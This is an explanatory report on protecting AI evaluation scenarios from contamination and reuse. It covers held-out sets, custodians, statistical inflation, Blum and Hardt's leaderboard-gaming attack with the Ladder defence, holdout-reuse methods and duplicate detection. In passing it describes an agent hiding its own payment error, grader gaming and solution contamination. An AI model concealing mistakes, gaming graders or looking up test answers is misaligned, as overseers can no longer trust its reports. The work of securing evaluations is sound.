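# Keeping development, quarantined and locked evaluation scenarios apart

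## What the partitions are and what they protect

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, scores what it does and reports the result, most often as a success rate. Companies use the results to compare models or decide whether to release them, and governments use them to judge what a model could do if misused. Both uses assume that the system would score similarly on new tasks. That assumption fails if the system has already seen the tasks or their answers, or if its engineers kept adjusting it until it passed these particular tasks. Evaluators therefore divide their tasks into sets with different access rules. Developers may study one set freely but have no access to another, which evaluators use to produce the reported score.

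### A scenario and its parts

The unit of division here is the scenario: one test case, made up of a situation given to an AI system and a rule for judging the response. (Usage varies. In HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford, the word covers "what we want to evaluate", as Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, report, which is broader than a single case.)

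The rest of this report uses an invented example with invented numbers. A company wants to know whether its office agent, a language model that can read mail, edit files and operate other software, discloses its own mistakes. The source for one scenario is an incident report about a clerk who paid the same invoice twice and told nobody. The generator, which turns the source into a test case, consists here of an employee, a template and a second language model that fills in the template. The prompt is a request to finish the week's payments and write a summary for the agent's manager. The environment contains a mailbox, a ledger, a payment tool and a log of the agent's earlier steps, including the double payment. The answer key identifies the double payment as the error and defines disclosure as mentioning it in the summary without being asked. The grader applies the key to what the agent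 wrote. For free text, the grader is usually another language model working from a rubric, a written scale of what earns which mark.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, the complete record of a trial the transcript, and the final state of the environment the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Many agent tests can be graded on the outcome alone. A disclosure test has to compare the outcome with the agent's summary, because the failure is a discrepancy between them.

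A multiple-choice question is much simpler. It has a few options and a one-letter answer key, so a short program can grade it. Blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 18.5% used only this format, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. They describe multiple choice as easy to score, open to gaming and seldom similar to real use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists what changes with language-model agents: nobody outside the developer knows the training data, free-text output needs a judge, and behaviour depends on the environment and the number of attempts allowed.

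Scenarios can leak from more places than multiple-choice questions can, and this is the difference that matters most when dividing them into sets. A leaked incident report or template can spoil every scenario built from it, whereas a leaked multiple-choice question spoils one item. A stray file in the environment can also contain the answer during the test.

### The four sets

The company in the example collects 60 sources and generates 20 scenarios from each, for a total of 1,200. It assigns all 20 scenarios from a source to the same set.

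| Set | Share of the example | Who may read it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 30 sources, 600 scenarios | Everyone on the project | Reading, running and tuning without limit |
| Locked | 20 sources, 400 scenarios | The custodian | The reported result only |
| Reserve | 10 sources, 200 scenarios | The custodian; no model has ever received it | Replacing or checking the locked set |
| Quarantined | Empty at the start | Whoever is settling the doubt | None until someone settles it |

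The team uses the development set to read failures, rewrite the agent's instructions and try out graders. A score on it helps the team but is poor evidence for anyone else, since the team has been working to raise it. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends three sets with no items in common (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Evaluators experiment by hand on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score, without looking at them during tuning. In this report, the exploratory and tuning sets both count as development.

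The example holds back half its scenarios, well above those proportions. The guidance treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. It focuses on capability tests and largely leaves agents, and tests of how a system tends to behave, to other documents. The disclosure test measures how an agent tends to behave, so it falls largely outside the guidance. The reason for the split still applies, because a team can tune an agent towards disclosure on familiar cases just as it can tune a model towards correct answers.

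A locked set needs a custodian, the person or body that keeps the locked scenarios and keys and runs the final evaluation. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, took on this role in July when it launched its AI Technology Evaluation. Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a sequestered environment. The programme is small so far, with three tests and results from a single model at launch. A weaker arrangement relies on participants to follow the rules. NIST's GenAI challenge, for example, forbids them to examine the test data by hand or train on it.

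The developer who is denied access to the locked scenarios can be an AI agent. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. The researchers isolate the optimising agent from the held-out test set, and a separate evaluation agent computes the score with a standard program, not with code that the optimising agent wrote.

The reserve becomes useful once the locked set has been used. After a run on a hosted model, the locked set's prompts have passed through the model company's servers, and the result has reached people who will build the next version. Neither has happened to the reserve, so the custodian can substitute it if the locked set leaks, or run both sets and compare the results if someone only suspects a leak.

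The quarantined partition holds scenarios that may be unfit for scoring. Suppose the company discovers that one of its 20 locked incident reports has been on a public website for two years. Counting those 20 scenarios might inflate the score, but releasing them to the developers would waste them if no model had trained on the page. The company therefore quarantines them, using them for neither tuning nor scoring, until someone has checked. It also quarantines any scenario whose answer key two reviewers dispute.

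### Why the generator's materials need a lock too

Sealing the 400 finished scenarios would do little good if the incident reports, template and prompt used to generate them stayed in a shared folder. A developer could use these to produce hundreds of scenarios much like the locked ones in an afternoon and tune on them, quite possibly without meaning any harm. The rubric also needs protection, because a team that knows the grader looks for the word "duplicate" can get the agent to use it.

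The custodian keeps the locked sources, drafts, rejected variants, generating prompts and grading notes with the scenarios. The issue is common. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some of their items from language models, and they advise checking such items for contamination when building the benchmark.

Total secrecy can make transcripts harder to review, though. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that AI transcript-review tools became more reliable once they could compare transcripts against the intended solutions. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share write-ups only on request, or protect them against automated scraping, to keep them out of training data and away from models under test. It also sees value in publishing transcripts for a representative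 subset of tasks while keeping a held-out set. In the example, the published transcripts could come from the development set.

### Four routes of contamination

Contamination here means any of the four routes by which information about scenarios or keys reaches the system or the people tuning it.

A model can train on the scenarios. The worst kind of contamination, according to *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023), occurs when a model trains on a benchmark's test portion and is then tested on it.

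Developers can tune against the scores even if no text leaks. A team that keeps whichever changes raise the score is fitting its system to that set of scenarios, and the problem grows with repeated testing.

Near-duplicate scenarios, which differ in wording but test the same thing, can end up on both sides of a split. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) propose that a new test is different enough from a known one if connecting the two is harder than solving the new one outright, though they concede this is hard to establish in practice.

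The system can also retrieve the answer during the test, from the web or from files left in its environment. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, call this "solution contamination" and distinguish it from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a fault in the scoring without finding the solution.

Several of these problems can affect the same task. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model must find a security flaw in a piece of code. If the task was in the training data, the model may write the attack from memory. If it was not, the model may still find the flaw described online. Either way it passes, and the evaluators learn little about whether it can discover flaws that nobody has described.

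The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives two reasons not to rely on testing for contamination afterwards instead of locking scenarios. No single detection method covers all types of contamination, and every method detects only contamination that has already happened, so a clean result today does not certify that the benchmark will stay clean. Evaluators therefore have to separate the scenarios first and use detection to check the separation.

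### How much 400 scenarios can show

Even a perfectly sealed set gives a score with some chance in it, because another 400 scenarios would have produced a slightly different number. If a system passes each of n independent scenarios with probability p, the standard error of its success rate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The evaluator does not know the true rate p, so they use the measured rate instead. For 70% on the 400 locked scenarios, this gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.0229, or about 2.3 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such measurements fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a reported 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 65.5% to 74.5%. Halving the error would take four times as many scenarios. The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent, but 20 scenarios from one incident report resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

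The reserve is a weak check for leaks. By the same formula, the standard error of a 70% score on its 200 scenarios is 3.2 points, so the standard error of the difference between the locked and reserve scores is √(2.3² + 3.2²), or about 4 points. A gap of less than about 8 points could be chance, so the comparison could easily miss a modest leak, although it would catch a very large one.

A modest leak can also matter. Suppose that two of the 20 locked sources have leaked and that the agent now passes all 40 of their scenarios, while its true rate on the other 360 is still 70%. Its expected score is 292 out of 400, or 73%. Chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference, so nobody could detect the inflation from the result. A larger test with the same share leaked wouldn't help, because its standard error would be smaller but its score would still be inflated by three points.

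Evaluators should at least report this uncertainty, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for standard errors or intervals with every result. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In its report AI 800-3, NIST uses a more refined method, a regression model that also estimates each item's difficulty, and finds that it measures uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression.

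### What a lock leaves untouched

A locked set protects a measurement from one kind of error, but it doesn't make the measurement valid. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A test has task validity if success at the task goes together with the ability being tested, and outcome validity if the grader passes every success and no failures. The disclosure test could lack both even if the set stayed locked. An agent that ends every summary with a long list of things that might have gone wrong would appear to disclose the double payment without having noticed it. A lenient grader might accept "some payments may need review" as disclosure.

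The partitions don't protect realism either, and sealing a test can reduce it. In the security example, cutting off the internet stops the model from looking up the flaw, but Gekker and colleagues point out that real attackers usually have internet access.

Wrong answer keys can distort a score more than sampling error does. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks couldn't be reproduced exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which the model acts), the model scored 95%. Anthropic's general remedy is to read many transcripts before trusting a score. Developers know the system best but aren't allowed to read transcripts from a locked set, so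 a faulty key can go unnoticed longer there than in an open set. Outsiders should therefore attempt the scenarios and challenge the keys before the set is locked.

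## Sealed tests and the cost of reusing them, to 2019

Two rules for keeping a test trustworthy are older than language models. The first is that the tester holds the data. NIST, for example, has long tested face recognition software on photographs that it does not share. In the test series it opened in 2017, a developer sends in a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own computers and sends back error rates but not the photographs.

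Physicists use blind analysis to keep their expectations from biasing their results. A team that knows roughly what answer to expect tends to look for mistakes until its measurement agrees, and then stop looking. In a blind analysis, someone adds a secret constant to the data or hides the region where a new particle would appear. The team uncovers the result only after settling every correction and every reason for discarding data.

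Neither rule covers a developer who gets a score, changes the system and comes back for another score. Each score reveals a little about the sealed data, even if nobody outside sees the data. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers worked out how much repeated testing could inflate a score, then checked how much it had done so in practice. The inflation they found was much smaller than the theory had shown was possible.

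### Picking the best of k attempts

The simplest kind of inflation requires no feedback. Suppose the company from the earlier example writes 50 prompts for its office agent and tries each on the 600 development scenarios. Suppose also that the prompts are equally good, so that with any of them the agent would disclose its mistake in 70% of all such scenarios. The 50 scores will still differ by chance, and the team keeps the highest.

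Each score is the true rate p plus an error. The error averages zero, and its standard deviation is the standard error from before, SE = √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70% and 600 scenarios, that is 0.0187, or 1.87 percentage points. With this many scenarios the errors are close to normally distributed, so the score of prompt i is roughly p + SE × Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard normal variable. If M is the largest of the k values Z₁ to Zₖ, the expected best score is

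E[best score] = p + SE × E[M]

Every single Zᵢ averages zero, but M does not, because the team looks only at the winner. A short argument shows how fast E[M] can grow. For any positive number t,

exp(t × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t × M)] ≤ k × exp(t²/2)

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The right-hand inequality holds because the largest of k positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, and each exp(t × Zᵢ) has mean exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), which gives E[M] ≤ √(2 ln k).

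For 50 prompts the bound is 2.80. If the errors are independent, the exact value is 2.25, so the expected best score is 70 + 1.87 × 2.25, or about 74.2%. The gain of about four points comes entirely from picking the highest score among prompts with the same true rate. The table shows the expected gain for other numbers of attempts and scenarios, again with a true rate of 70% and independent errors.

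| Equally good attempts | 100 scenarios | 600 scenarios | 10,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 points | 2.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 50 | 10.3 points | 4.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 200 | 12.6 points | 5.1 points | 1.3 points |

The number of attempts matters less than the number of scenarios. With 600 scenarios, going from 50 attempts to 200 adds about a point to the gain, while cutting the scenarios from 600 to 100 more than doubles it.

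Selection inflates the best score less when the prompts' errors are positively correlated than when they are independent. Fifty prompts for the same agent will mostly fail on the same awkward scenarios, so their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error splits into a part that all the prompts share and a part of its own. The shared part shifts all 50 scores equally, so only the separate part affects which prompt is selected. The standard deviation of that part is SE × √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the expected best score falls from 74.2% to about 71.9%.

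Real differences between prompts also shrink the bias. If one prompt is truly ten points better than the rest, the team will pick it nearly every time, and luck will have little effect on the choice. The bias is worst when the prompts are about equally good, which is likely late in a project, when the obvious improvements have already been made. In all these cases, the team can remove the bias by running the winner once on scenarios that played no part in choosing it, where the lucky prompt's expected score is 70% again.

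### How to climb a leaderboard without learning anything

The team in that example wrote all its prompts before seeing a score, but developers usually write each new prompt after looking at the last result. This makes prompt tuning a form of adaptive reuse, which can inflate a score much faster.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed this with an attack on a machine-learning competition modelled on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions for test items whose correct labels only the organisers know. Kaggle scores part of the test set on a public leaderboard during the competition and keeps the rest for a private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) points out that a contestant who led the public leaderboard for a month could in theory finish last.

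The attack requires no data and no model. Take a test with yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which count for the public score.

1. The contestant submits many lists of random guesses, say 1,000.
2. The leaderboard returns a score for each. The scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.
3. The contestant discards every list that scored below 50%. The remaining 500 or so average about 50.6%.
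4. For each item, the contestant takes a majority vote among the remaining lists and submits the result.

Each surviving list is only slightly more likely than chance to be right on any public item, but the vote combines 500 of them. By a rough calculation, the vote scores about 61% on the public set. The best of the 1,000 random lists would have scored about 52.6%. On items outside the public set, the vote is no more accurate than random guessing.

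Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation from this attack grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public items. In the best-of-k case, it grows only with √((ln k)/n). They simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them public. Kaggle's method, which releases every score to five decimal places, gave a strongly inflated score to a list that was still random on the other 8,000 labels.

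Few developers would do this on purpose, but a team does something similar in good faith when it tries 50 small changes to a prompt and puts every change after which the score went up into the final version.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose giving contestants less information. A contestant mainly wants to know whether a new submission beats the previous best, so their algorithm, the Ladder, releases a new score only when the improvement exceeds a clear margin. They state the algorithm for error rates, but the version below is for a score where higher is better.

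1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as two percentage points, and starts with no best score.
2. A submission arrives, and the organiser computes its score on the hidden data.
3. If the score beats the current best by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, stores it as the new best and releases it.
4. If it does not, the organiser releases the old best again, and the contestant learns nothing about how close the attempt came.

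The contestant now learns very little from random lists. Once one of them sets a slightly lucky best score, nearly all the others get the same reply, so the contestant can't tell the slightly good lists from the slightly bad ones.

The proof works by counting the possible feedback. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the leaderboard can improve only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. Everything a contestant learns from it therefore fits in a short message listing which submissions improved the score and what each new score was. Few such messages are possible, so the feedback could have led to few different submissions. The usual statistical bounds for submissions written in advance then apply to all of them at once. With a well-chosen η, the released best score stays within a constant factor times (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best score, a bound that depends on the number of submissions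 only through its logarithm.

This is a large improvement in theory, but the guarantee is weak for a small test. With 600 scenarios, 50 submissions and the most favourable step size, Blum and Hardt's formula limits the error only to about 38 points, at 95% confidence. If the 50 submissions were written in advance, a standard inequality would limit it to 8 points. These formulas cover the worst possible contestant, so the actual error would normally be far smaller, but a company couldn't cite the theorem to support its score.

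For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with a rough significance test, which they acknowledge is a heuristic. The margin becomes s/√n, where s measures how much the new submission and the old best differ from item to item. This version withstood their attack. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test items, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. They consider the contest a difficult benchmark for their method because it had shown little overfitting to begin with. When they compared the public leader with the next nine entries on the private data, correcting for the number of comparisons, only two differed significantly from it, so most of the order at the top was noise under either system.

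*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the rounded best scores the Ladder releases, and proposes releasing a resampled estimate instead. A contestant with several accounts can collect more feedback than the organiser intended, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added random noise to both the comparison and the released score, reducing the error from roughly n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5). He also proved that no method whose released scores stay close to the measured ones can do better than n^(−1/3).

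### A holdout set that mostly repeats the training score

The Ladder suits a contest, where only the best entry matters. Analysts often want to know about every attempt, and a separate line of research addressed their problem by borrowing from differential privacy, which adds noise to answers about a database so that changing any one person's record hardly affects them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, recognized that the same property prevents overfitting, because an analyst can't fit a model to the chance features of particular records if no answer depends much on any one of them.

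A year later, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a reusable holdout set. The analyst may do anything with the training set, which corresponds to the development set here. An algorithm called Thresholdout controls access to the holdout set, using a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. When the analyst asks how accurate a classifier is, the algorithm works as follows.

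1. Before the first question, the algorithm adds random noise to T, so that the analyst cannot find out exactly where the threshold lies.
2. For each question it computes the classifier's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set, and compares the gap between them with the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the answer is the training accuracy. The analyst could have computed that figure alone, and learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
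4. If the gap is larger, the classifier has probably overfitted the training set. The answer is then the holdout accuracy with noise added. The algorithm takes one unit off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The analyst picks a tolerance τ and a failure probability β. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer lies within τ of the true value as long as the budget lasts. The required size of the holdout set grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget. Questions on which the training set and the holdout set agree therefore add little to the required size, which depends mainly on how many disagreements the budget allows.

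The formulas in the proof also require an impractically large holdout set, about five million items for 50 questions, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use, and they chose looser settings for their own experiment.

That experiment used artificial data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records, and each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label on the training set, checked them against the holdout set, and kept those whose correlations had the same sign and were large enough on both. The final classifier predicted the label by a vote among the kept attributes with the strongest training correlations.

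With 500 attributes, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set, but its true accuracy, measured on fresh data, was 50%. The analyst had checked every step on held-out data, as many careful people do, and the repeated checks had made the holdout set unreliable. When she used Thresholdout for these checks instead, with a threshold of four points, the false gain disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. In another version, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout. Each result is an average over 100 runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the first version, with as many attributes as records and no signal at all, is a very severe test of an ordinary holdout set.

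### Answering only yes or no

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, restricted the answers further. A researcher explores one part of the data freely, proposes a hypothesis and a test for it, and learns from the holdout set only whether the hypothesis passed. The researcher may keep proposing hypotheses until k of them have passed.

If s is the largest number of proposals allowed, and each test wrongly passes a false hypothesis with probability at most p, the chance of any false pass is at most sᵏ × p. The case k = 1, where testing stops at the first pass, shows why. Every answer before that pass is "no", so the researcher could in principle have written down all the proposals in advance by assuming a "no" each time. The holdout set affects only when the researcher stops. Making each test s times stricter is therefore enough, as it would be for a list of s proposals fixed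 beforehand.

In the office agent example, suppose the custodian keeps a separate set of 600 scenarios to tell the team whether a prompt's true rate is above 70%. To limit the risk of any false pass to 5% over 50 proposals, each test may have a false-pass rate of 0.1%, which puts the pass mark at about 76%. A prompt with a true rate of 80% would almost certainly pass. One with a true rate of 75% would fail about two times in three, and the team would never learn that it was a real improvement. If the team wanted to go on until two prompts had passed, the false-pass rate for each test would have to be another 50 times lower.

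The two holdout methods run out for different reasons. Thresholdout uses up its budget when a proposal turns out to have overfitted the training data, so a team with many bad ideas soon exhausts it. The Generic Holdout tolerates a huge number of bad ideas but is used up by successful ones. Nakkiran and Błasiok claim no technical novelty, noting that Dwork and colleagues had already described a near mirror image of the mechanism. Their contribution is to show how little information an analyst needs from the holdout to avoid believing something false.

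But an evaluation report needs a success rate, which a yes-or-no answer does not give. Nakkiran and Błasiok advise keeping a second holdout set for such figures and using it after the first has confirmed a hypothesis. They also suggest that scientific journals could keep holdout data in a vault and test each paper's claim on it before publication, which would make the journal a custodian in the sense used here.

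### Rebuilding two famous image tests

By 2019 image recognition was a good field for testing whether reusing a test set inflates scores. Researchers had tuned their models against the same two public test sets for about a decade, so any inflation should have been large. The two sets were CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in a thousand.

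Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images) in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing on the same image collections, choosing ImageNet photographs from a similar period and giving the labellers the same instructions. They then tested a wide range of published models on both the old and the new images.

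Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain this drop.

This drop could be the damage that the theory predicted, but Recht and colleagues split it into three parts: sampling error, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and the effect of tuning to the old ones. Nobody can separate tuning from difficulty using a single model, but the two should produce different patterns across many models. Later models followed more years of tuning, so if tuning to the test set explained the drop, much of their improvement on the old images should disappear on the new ones.

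Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.69 points. Better models therefore tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to harder images, and they cite a second experiment in support. They had asked crowd workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given object, and recorded the share of workers who selected each one. From the same pool, they then built three versions of the new ImageNet test. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when they matched the selection rates of the original images, but by only 3.2 points when they used photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected. With the most frequently selected photographs, it rose by 2.1 points. They had checked the labels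 in all three versions, yet this seemingly minor choice of photographs moved the scores by about 14 points.

Recht and colleagues could have missed overfitting if a decade of tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the slopes and rankings would look much the same. To rule that out, they would have needed test images drawn at random from the original pool and kept hidden since, and they knew of none.

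### A hundred and twenty Kaggle competitions

Kaggle had data of this kind, because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. In 2019 Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used the split to study 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants saw their public scores during the competition but their private scores only at the end. Systematically better results on the public part would be a sign of overfitting, without the doubt about whether the new images were harder. They compared the two scores for all submissions and then for the top 10%. For competitions scored by accuracy, they also tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce.

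Most of the competitions showed little sign of overfitting. The evidence was less clear for the best submissions, but any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. A few competitions showed large gaps between public and private scores, and most of these had an identifiable fault. In one, on decoding brain recordings, the organisers had divided the data by test subject, so the public and private parts differed from the start. Others had tiny test sets, such as one with 400 public and 100 private items and another with 209 of each.

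This conflicts with what Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014, when they cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting and pointed to discussions on its forums. Part of the disagreement probably comes from looking at ranks rather than scores. Contestants notice when they drop 50 places between the public and the private leaderboard. But as Roelofs and colleagues explain, if hundreds of entries have nearly the same score, ordinary noise can reshuffle them even though nobody's score has changed much. *Kaggle Chronicles*, a more recent study of 15 years of the site, also finds that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variance. The comparison of 120 competitions is much better evidence of the size of the typical effect than forum complaints are.

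### Why the damage was smaller than feared

Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason. Researchers who only care whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore small changes in score, are informally following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues repeat this suggestion and add another. The worst-case theory allows for any conceivable submission, including lists of random guesses, whereas real models come from similar training methods applied to the same training data, which leaves far fewer ways to fit the chance features of a test set. They say their experiments don't favour one explanation over the other.

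When competitors make the same mistakes, there is also less room for one to win by luck, as with the 50 prompts. Recht and colleagues noticed that many CIFAR-10 models failed on the same images, and Blum and Hardt saw the same among the top 50 entries in the photo contest.

The size of ImageNet's test set, 50,000 images, probably explains much of why reusing it inflated scores so little. If 1,000 models each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best would be expected to score only about 0.6 points too high on it. With 600 scenarios and a true rate of 70%, the best of 1,000 would be expected to score about 6 points too high.

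### From 50,000 images to 600 scenarios

A scenario set for an AI agent often has a few hundred items, and the Kaggle study contains few competitions that small. Roelofs and colleagues list 34 competitions that used plain accuracy and give test-set sizes for 32 of them. Only six of those had 600 public items or fewer, and at least two of the six are among the outliers with suspicious gaps between public and private scores. Gaps in such small competitions are weak evidence, however, because with 400 public items, 100 private items and an accuracy of 70%, a single submission's two scores can differ by 10 points by chance.

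Other small tests have the same problem. The search-engine benchmark described in *MS MARCO* (2021) had 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The system at the top of the public leaderboard ranked third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the measure. The drop could be due to overfitting, but ranks vary so much on 45 queries that it could equally be noise.

Studies of automatic tuning give more direct reason to worry. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews experiments in which a program searched for a learning algorithm's best settings. In one experiment, scores were often lower on the final test than on the data used to choose the settings, especially for datasets with about 1,000 observations or fewer, although longer searches did not widen the gap. In 2018, Lévesque tuned one type of classifier on 118 datasets and also found a serious problem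 where data were scarce. These problems arose in ordinary tuning, without any attack, on datasets about the size of a typical scenario set.

Two further differences make the Kaggle results look more reassuring than they should. Kaggle contestants received a number for each submission and could not see the correct labels of the test items. A team that is free to read its scenario set gets far richer feedback, because it sees every failure in full and can write a prompt that addresses it. Kaggle also limited how often contestants could submit, and contestants knew that a private test would decide the prizes. Roelofs and colleagues ask whether limits on reuse make results more reliable, but they can't answer this from their data because the competitions they studied already had such limits and a sealed final test.

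The image results on difficulty carry over better. Rankings held on new images but scores did not, and a safety evaluation often depends on the score, as when a company will release an agent only above a certain disclosure rate. A difference in difficulty can also be mistaken for a leak. If the company in the example writes its reserve scenarios a year after the locked ones, with different reviewers, a ten-point gap between the two sets may exist only because the new reviewers kept harder cases. To use the comparison to detect leaks, the company has to put all the sources through the same review first, then assign them at random to the locked and reserve sets.

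## Finding duplicates after models began training on the web, 2020 to 2026

Kaggle's contestants never saw the labels they were trying to predict, but a language model may have been trained on a whole test, answers included, before anyone evaluates it on that test. Developers train these models on text from much of the web, where public benchmarks appear as original files, copies in other people's projects, forum threads about single questions, and translations. Test items therefore enter the training data without anyone choosing to put them there.

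*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for overlap with its benchmarks and tried to delete it, but a bug left some of it in. OpenAI then made a "clean" version of each benchmark, dropping every example that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, and tested the model on what remained. Other developers made similar comparisons. According to *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023), they generally found only a small gap between scores on the clean and full versions, in either direction, even where the overlap was heavy.

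But *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which followed the same procedure, warns that the clean examples may not be a fair sample of the benchmark. If the leaked questions were the easy, popular ones, even a model that had memorised nothing would score lower on the clean remainder. The comparison also assumes that a leak helps only with the leaked questions, which later experiments contradict.

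A team with a locked set needs to search for duplicates in two places, and the same methods work for both. It compares the locked scenarios with its own development scenarios, which in the running example means checking 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs. The team has both of these sets. It would also like to compare the locked scenarios with the model's training data, but that may contain trillions of words, and the model's owner rarely shows it to anyone.

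### Comparing the words

Here is one locked scenario, shortened to two sentences: "The log shows that the agent paid the invoice twice. It must finish the week's payments and write a summary for its manager." Suppose the development set contains these three scenarios.

| Development scenario | Text | Same test? |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit | The log shows that the agent paid the bill twice. It must finish the month's payments and write a summary for its manager. | Yes |
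| Rewrite | Yesterday the assistant sent a supplier double the money owed for one delivery. Outstanding transfers come next, then an email telling Dana how everything went. | Yes |
| Control | The log shows that the agent paid the invoice once. It must finish the week's payments and write a summary for its manager. | No, because the agent has nothing to disclose |

Comparing hashes is the check that takes the least computing. A program puts each text into a standard form (lower case, no punctuation, single spaces) and converts it into a short code, called a hash. Identical texts get identical hashes, and different texts almost never do, so false alarms are very rare. But changing one word changes the hash, so the check misses both duplicates here. A custodian can still send the hashes to a model company and have it search its training data, without handing over the scenarios.

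An n-gram check looks for shared runs of n consecutive words. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, give the formula they used to compare their test sets with their training data:

R = (number of n-grams in the test set that also occur in the training data) ÷ (number of n-grams in the test set) × 100%

The locked scenario has 23 words, so it contains 17 runs of seven words and 11 runs of thirteen. The last column of the next table gives the Jaccard similarity, explained below.

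| Compared with the locked scenario | Shared 7-grams | Shared 13-grams | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 4 of 17 | 0 of 11 | 0.82 |
| Rewrite | 0 of 17 | 0 of 11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 10 of 17 | 1 of 11 | 0.90 |

GPT-3's rule, which counts a single shared 13-gram as overlap, wrongly flags the control and misses both duplicates. Matching shorter runs of words catches the light edit but also picks up more stock phrases. No setting catches the rewrite, which shares no two consecutive words with the original. Multiple-choice tests also cause false alarms. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows two different algebra questions that an n-gram check matches because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

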